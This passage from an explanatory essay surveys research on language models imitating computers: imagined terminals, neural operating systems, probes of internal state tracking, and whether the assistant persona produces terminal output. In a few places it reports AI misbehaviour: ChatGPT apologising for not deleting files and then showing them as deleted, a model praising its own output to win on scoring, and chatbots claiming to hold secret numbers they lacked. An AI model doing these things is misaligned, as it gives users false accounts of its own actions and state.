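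A picture of the screen is an unreliable record of such facts. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) points out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Some changes don't appear at all. When a user deletes everything in a folder, the files should then be in the Trash, which isn't on screen at the time.

In *StateCraft*, Venturoli, Savov and colleagues (2026) use the Trash as their example and move the state back out of the video model. A language model updates a graph of folders and their contents, and a video model draws whichever folder is open. The researchers tested this system on a file manager and trained NeuralOS on the same recordings for comparison. Each session included two visits to the same folder, separated by up to 512 actions elsewhere. On a scale where 1 means identical pictures, StateCraft's two views of the folder scored close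 to 0.9. Most of the other systems scored between 0.5 and 0.6, little better than the 0.5 for a plausible but unrelated folder.

The folder's contents never changed during this test, so the test measured whether StateCraft could remember a folder, not whether deleted files reached the Trash. The researchers also supplied the file names at the first visit, because no model could have guessed them. As with Web World Models, people had to decide beforehand what kinds of things the graph could contain.

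Because the graph is readable, a person can edit it and check whether the screen changes to match. When the researchers changed a file's type while its folder was out of view, the new type appeared in 98% of cases when the folder was reopened. When they added a file to an empty part of the screen, it appeared in only 48% of cases. Across all the edits, the change appeared 81% of the time, so even a fully accurate graph wouldn't guarantee a correct screen.

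### When a machine is no longer imagined

The designs differ in what holds the state and in what is allowed to change it:

| Design | Where the state is | What changes it | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 terminal | The transcript | Each new command and output | Responds to any command | Errors become part of the history |
| Trace2Env | A written record | A model proposes, code checks | Works from recordings alone | The model can overlook a change |
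| Web World Models | Program data | Code | Rules always hold | Someone must program each kind of action |
| NeuralOS | Numbers in a network | The network | Needs no working program to copy | Loses facts and can't be inspected |
| StateCraft | An editable graph | A language model | People can read and correct it | The picture may not match |

Zhuge and colleagues compare kinds of system by their "source of truth", which for a conventional computer is its programs and stored state. One way to identify it is to see what happens when the output is wrong. If the 2022 terminal listed a deleted file, later replies could treat the listing as evidence that the file existed. In a Web World Model, the model might describe a locked door as open, but the code would still keep the player out, as it would in an ordinary computer game. The model may still have made up other details, such as the door's colour.

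Trace2Env falls in between. Its entry for `report.txt` is stored data that stays the same until the software commits another change. But the entry changed because a model judged that `rm` would delete the file, not because a program ran the command. Unless a rule or template applies, the user sees text the model wrote, which could still show the contents of a file recorded as deleted.

The state's reliability matters more than where it is stored. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, concludes that a world model must produce "verifiable, reproducible world state" before people can use it as a world. Zhuge and colleagues set a higher standard for a completely neural computer. It must be able to run any program, keep the routines users install, and behave consistently until someone deliberately reprograms it. A network that met those conditions would be a computer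 even if all its files were numbers that nobody could read. NeuralOS is far from meeting them, since it often loses a folder within seconds.

Programmers could also replace an imagined terminal with real code one command at a time. Once ordinary code handles `rm`, `cp`, `ls` and `cat`, the terminal has a working file system, although a model may still invent the text of unopened files. Each further command leaves less for the model to make up. If programmers covered every command, they would have written an ordinary operating system, which would return an error for any program that wasn't installed.

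## What the coherence and the errors show about the model

The 2022 terminal had no code for `rm` or `cat`, only a transcript and a model, yet it often gave the right answer about a file. Some people conclude that the model keeps an internal record of what the files contain. A bolder conclusion is that a coherent session has a definite machine behind it, whose unopened folders already have contents. People also disagree about whether the output comes from the assistant playing a terminal or from something that has little to do with the assistant.

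### From a correct answer to an internal record

The best evidence for an internal record comes from the program that Neal altered with `tr` so that it printed "go go" instead of "ho ho". ChatGPT had no disk to read the file's new contents from, so it must have represented them somewhere inside the model.

Copying from earlier in the transcript may be the whole explanation for much of what people saw in 2022, including Degrave's jokes. It can't explain the altered program's output, because no earlier line contained "go go". When Neal later moved the program to another folder and ran it there, ChatGPT could have copied "go go" from an earlier reply, but it could just as easily have copied "Ho Ho", the output of another program with the same file name. To pick the right line, it had to connect the new folder with the old one, and the old one with a particular version of the program. So even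 copying requires some way to keep track of which contents go with which name.

That answers the sceptic, but it leaves open what kind of record the model has. A disk changes when a command runs, before anyone asks about the file. A model could work the same way and revise an internal list of files after each command. It could also do nothing with the `tr` command until Neal ran the program, and only then work out the answer from the transcript. Either method would print "go go". *Thinking Machines* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, favours the second method. It describes models as rebuilding a program's state from the regular patterns of code, rather than holding it as a discrete object.

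The output can't settle this, so researchers have looked at the numbers inside the network.

### What researchers find inside

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact, such as whether a piece occupies a certain square on a game board, from the numbers that represent a token inside a transformer. Researchers fit the formula on some text, and if it also works on other text, the numbers contain the fact in an easily readable form.

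The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each listed move names one square, but the move also flips some of the opponent's pieces, and the list doesn't record those flips. Probes could still recover the whole board, and *From Tokens to States* (2026) puts their accuracy at over 99%. A text predictor can therefore represent a state that its text never spells out. This is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because Othello-GPT had only one small world to learn and every training example came from it.

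*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may recover information that the rest of the network cannot use. Researchers can check for this by changing the numbers the probe reads and seeing whether the output changes too.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this with large general models, including Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, the first character uses beer and the second uses coffee, so when the model is asked what the second character believes is in the second container, the correct answer is coffee. A companion story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses different drinks, and the correct answer is tea.

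The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on both stories, then copied the numbers for the final token from the companion story into the original one. When they did this at any layer from 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions. They had evidently copied a pointer to the drink mentioned first, and the model followed that pointer in the original story. After layer 56, the same operation produced "tea", because by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

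Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a "lookback", and it makes the sceptic's objection look weaker. The model does copy from the transcript, but it uses an internal index of what belongs to what to find the right place to copy from. The experiments used only stories that the model had answered questions about correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when a model combines the starting contents of a box with later changes to work out what it holds. Their test closely resembles a file system. The text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a question about what one box contains. They tested general models of 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

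Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once they know which box matters, rather than keeping a running account of all the boxes as they read. If the models kept such an account, probes on the last token of the question should be able to locate every object. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes found the right box for fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box the question asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

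The models handled removal more oddly. When told to remove the jar from Box 2, they attached a mark to the word "jar" that made it a less likely answer for every box. The usual version of the test has only one of each object, so this shortcut causes no errors there. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should fail and wrote new cases. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, with equivalent terminal commands for folders `a` and `b`.

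| Instruction | Terminal equivalent | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when it is in Box 3 | `rm a/hat` when only `b/hat` exists, then `ls b` | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has one | `rm a/pill` when `b/pill` also exists, then `ls b` | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | `rm b/peach`, `touch a/peach`, then `ls a` | 62% | 1% |

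When the researchers erased the mark from inside the larger model, the missing object came back in 59% of the hat failures and 74% of the pill failures, so the mark was causing many of the errors. It records that something was removed but doesn't reliably record where from. ChatGPT avoided this mistake in Neal's session, where one program called `z` still ran after he had moved the other. But his command used `flub/*` instead of the file's name, so such a mark had no file name to attach to.

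Llama-3.1 and CodeLlama are old models, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A current reasoning model could list the contents of every box before answering. The box task also differs from Neal's program because every correct answer about a box is a word already in the text, whereas "go go" wasn't in the transcript. Tang and colleagues suspect that this difference matters. They contrast their result with *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), in which small models trained on sequences of shuffles did combine the changes from layer to layer. ChatGPT may have done something similar with `tr`, but outsiders can't probe the 2022 model to find out.

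So we can infer an internal record, to a modest extent. Large models build internal links between names, places and contents, and changing those links changes the answer. But the general models that Tang and colleagues studied do most of the assembly when somebody asks, rather than keeping an up-to-date record at all times as a disk would.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can give the right answer nearly every time and still lack a coherent account of the system it is imitating. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary tests may not detect this. Its example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full. The problem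 is even simpler in a terminal, where a program that answers every `touch` and `rm` with an empty line will be right almost every time without tracking any files.

Vafa and colleagues' solution is to compare histories. Here are two ways to arrive at the same folder:

`touch a b`
`touch a b c; rm c`

Apart from timestamps, a real machine behaves identically after either line, however long the session continues. A model that has learned how the machine works should therefore allow the same continuations after both. The researchers call this compression. They also test for distinction, which requires different continuations when two histories lead to different states.

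They applied these tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. These models were small and specialized, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The one trained on shortest routes did extremely well by the usual standards. Its next turn was legal almost every time, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe identified the intersection it had reached in 91% of cases. But it scored only 0.10 out of 1 for compression. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model usually allowed different directions from there depending on the route taken.

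This made the model bad at handling detours, which the researchers forced by replacing some of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With no detours, 99% of its routes were valid. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced this to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. A user who types an unexpected command forces a similar detour on an imagined terminal.

A model trained on random routes instead of sensible ones did much better, still producing valid routes 93% of the time when the researchers replaced half its turns. It scored 0.50 for compression and almost perfectly for distinction. Likewise, in Othello, a model trained on artificial games passed the new tests and one trained on championship games did badly, although the two had scored about equally on older tests. Recorded terminal sessions are more like championship games, since people mostly type commands that make sense. Training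 on purposeful sessions also caused NeuralOS's error with the close button.

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave large general models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are not direct evidence about current ones. They show that a model can be perfectly accurate on even a very small task and still have an incoherent account of it.

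*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later returned to small models and tested what they could do with their knowledge. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that has found Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described its answers were nonsense, such as a cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass, and each sample of solar systems gave a different formula. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which took up the same problem, calls the reason for the failure unclear.

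With Othello, the same team trained models further to reproduce the board. The models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. They had recovered "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves.

This result is compatible with the 99% accuracy of the Othello-GPT probes because the methods measure different things. A probe can pick out any information in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns something new. Their result also suggests that an imagined terminal may lose track of settings that don't affect its output for a while. Training rewards a model for tracking whatever affects the next few lines, and a setting that changes nothing on the screen for 50 commands contributes little to the next prediction until the output depends on it.

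### From a coherent session to a definite machine

Even if every listing in an imagined terminal agreed with the last and every file kept its contents, this wouldn't show that the imagined computer had definite contents before its user explored it. A real computer is consistent in this way because its files are already on a single disk before anyone looks.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the best-known reason to reject this. In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot in the first role will say that it has an object in mind, answer sensibly, and, when the guesser gives up, name an object that fits all its answers. But if the guesser regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. If it had chosen an object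 at the start, the name would have stayed the same. Shanahan and colleagues say that all the objects consistent with the answers so far exist in "superposition", and that each new answer rules some out. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this with a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which there is no object beforehand and one takes shape through the questions.

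The same test works on a folder that nobody has listed. An earlier listing shows that `Documents` exists, and a user types `ls Documents` for the first time, then resamples the reply 20 times from the same transcript. A real disk would list the same files every time, but the model will probably list a tax return in one reply, a thesis in another and a CV in a third. None of those files was in the folder before the model listed them. Once the user continues from one reply, its files are in the transcript, and a good model will stick to them.

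How much the replies vary depends on the folder. A new listing of `/bin` should nearly always include `cat` and `ls`, because the model learned in training that nearly every Linux machine has them there. A folder that the user has just created with `mkdir` should be empty every time, because the transcript includes the command that created it. The contents of `Documents` should vary more, because neither training nor the transcript does much to determine them.

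On a real disk, `ls Documents`, `ls -l Documents` and `find Documents` all agree on the names, whichever one the user types first. To test an imagined disk for this, one would copy the session, type a different command in each copy, and compare the results. Resampling a single command might reveal only the randomness of the sampling, since at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, `ls Documents` should give the same listing every time. But even at temperature zero, the model has no stored list to keep the names the same across different commands.

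Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a general version of the point. It's easiest to follow with two possible disks. Let H be the session so far, and suppose it is compatible with a disk where `Documents` contains only `taxes.pdf` and with another where it contains only `thesis.tex`. A real machine with the first disk must print `taxes.pdf`, and one with the second must print `thesis.tex`. The model draws its reply from

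p(o | H, `ls Documents`)

The model's distribution over replies is the same for either disk, because the visible conversation H is consistent with both. One distribution cannot guarantee two different answers. So a model that has only the visible conversation cannot guarantee replies that match a secret fixed at the start if the conversation does not determine that secret.

They also ran the experiment with copied conversations. A model played the host in Hangman and claimed to have chosen a word. Partway through, the researchers split the game into several copies. In one they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that still fit. A host with a real secret would say yes to one word and no to the rest. Standard chat models failed this test whatever their size, as did models with add-on memory systems designed to retrieve facts. Models with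 a private notebook, whose contents went back into the prompt at every turn, could pass.

The notebook shows how to get around the argument. Shanahan and colleagues had noted that a chatbot could write its object down in a monologue hidden from the user, or in code in the visible chat. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the other places where a chatbot might keep a secret. Its parameters don't change during a conversation, and all its users share them. The software saves intermediate results to speed up generation, but it calculates them entirely from the text, so they can't contain a choice that the text leaves out. Many services discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. Some newer ones keep it, so a model could plan the contents of `Documents` there in advance, but only if it wrote the plan down.

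Even if the model makes no mistakes, a single session can't show that anything existed behind its answers. Kocakir and Ugurdag analyse a game in which a host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess. An ideal host with no number could pick each score at random, in proportion to how many of the numbers still possible would produce it, and would never contradict itself. In 300 simulated games, players needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat this host, exactly as many as against an honest one.

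Real chatbots are far from this ideal. On 26 November 2026, the researchers played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. It contradicted itself in all five, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end it either named a number that contradicted most of its scores or said it had forgotten the number. In the researchers' simulations, even a host that is consistent with its earlier answers on 95% of turns contradicts itself in 12% of games.

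Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to detect a missing choice without waiting for a contradiction. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model really picks one number each time, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1:

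P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05 because they said no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the right one, mostly because it said yes to 7. But its total was 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20, which suggests it hadn't really chosen a number. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either, since a model could get a total of 1 by always treating 7 as the answer when asked.

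Imagined disks seem much more solid than these secret numbers, probably because the replies reveal more about them. In the guessing game, the host has to find a score that is compatible with all the earlier scores, which is difficult even for someone who can see them. The first `ls` prints the folder's contents in full, and the model can look them up from then on.

Something inside the model may correspond to the open possibilities. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately took no position on this. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six general models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards but not trained for the experiment. They fed each one 20,000 letters produced by a simple machine that moves between a few hidden states and prints a letter at each move. An ideal predictor of the letters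 would keep a probability for every hidden state. Let b(i) be the probability that the machine is in state i, and T(i, x, j) the probability that from state i it prints the letter x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the predictor updates to

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / P(x)

where P(x), the overall probability of seeing x, makes the new values add up to 1.

Probes could read these probabilities from inside the models. At the best layer, the fit ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the relevant numbers with ones for an unrelated set of probabilities made the models' predictions much worse, while replacements that matched the true probabilities did little harm. The models were evidently using a spread of possibilities rather than a single state.

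The parallel with `Documents` is only partial. The letter-printing machine really was in one of its states, and the models needed thousands of letters before their predictions settled. Nobody has probed a model in the same way for the contents of an unopened folder. But the experiment makes it reasonable to think of an imagined computer as a range of possible machines that narrows as the session goes on, rather than as one machine that the user gradually uncovers.

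### Who is producing the output

The forum commenter who compared ChatGPT to a friend playing a computer without taking notes was describing who produces the output as well as how accurate it is. In that description, the assistant is the only speaker, and the terminal is a part it plays on request. Malhotra saw his Claude sessions differently. In the talk that Latent Space recorded, he said one could coax Claude into letting the assistant "take a back seat", so that the user interacts with the simulator directly, "or at least what I like to consider directly". In Janus's terms, a user only ever interacts with simulacra, so Malhotra's claim is defensible if it means that the terminal is a separate simulacrum on the same level as the assistant.

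The obvious reason to infer that an assistant is behind the terminal is that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to reply as an assistant, and a terminal appeared when the user asked that assistant for one. The main objection is that a base model, which has no assistant to play the part, can also continue a terminal session. Shanahan and colleagues add that the assistant is itself a role. They describe a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath, which removes any reason to treat the assistant as the real speaker by default.

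The objection shows that a model can produce a terminal without an assistant, but the assistant may still be present when ChatGPT produces one. This is testable, because if the assistant is playing the terminal, its habits should keep appearing in the output.

In McKee and Noever's Windows session, ChatGPT apologized in the assistant's voice for not deleting the files, then listed an empty folder as if it had deleted them. This fits neither account neatly. An actor who declines to do something on stage doesn't usually continue as though it had happened.

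Refusals in newer tests are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5's refusals in *GlobeBench* came almost entirely from its cyberattack safeguards. A company can train such safeguards into the model or add a separate filter, and a filter's refusal would not be evidence of who was writing the terminal's output. Commentary can also mislead, since Qwen-AgentWorld praised its own output because of the scoring, not because an underlying assistant was commenting on it.

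A less obvious sign is the kind of mistake the terminal makes. ChatGPT and related models often showed broken commands succeeding, such as Degrave's command with an unclosed quotation mark. A helpful assistant would do this, since the user plainly wanted the program to run. But web tutorials mostly show commands that succeed, so a base model might make the same mistake. Giving a few hundred broken commands to the base and assistant versions of one model would help distinguish these explanations. If only the assistant let the commands succeed, its helpfulness would be the likely cause.

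In Malhotra's session, Claude typed the user's commands as well as the computer's replies, which supports his view. A model continuing a record of a terminal session would naturally do this, but it would be strange for an assistant that had agreed to play only the computer. Degrave's nested ChatGPT also complicates the role-play account, because the assistant would be playing a computer that runs a copy of the assistant.

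The strongest evidence that a model can imitate an environment without assistant training comes from 2025. Li and colleagues trained simulators of ALFWorld and other text environments from the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training. Both simulators beat all seven assistant models in the same tests, but they had also been trained on recordings of those environments. A fair comparison would train base and assistant models on the same recordings. Latent Space reports that ChatGPT seemed to get worse at creative simulation after updates, particularly when OpenAI retired the mode in which a model simply continued a text. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it is an impression rather than a measurement.

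This evidence suggests that Malhotra's account fits models trained from the start to imitate environments. The commenter's account fits chat products better, because the assistant's training can interrupt or alter the output even when something else seems to be tracking the files. The size of this effect probably varies with the model and the prompt.

Researchers could test this more directly with the methods that Tang and colleagues used on deletions. They could look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes an assistant's ordinary replies from other text, check whether it is present while the model writes the output of `ls`, and then erase it. If the apologies disappeared but the listings stayed just as accurate, the assistant would have been producing only the interruptions. If the listings also became less accurate, the commenter would have been right that the assistant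 was producing the machine too.
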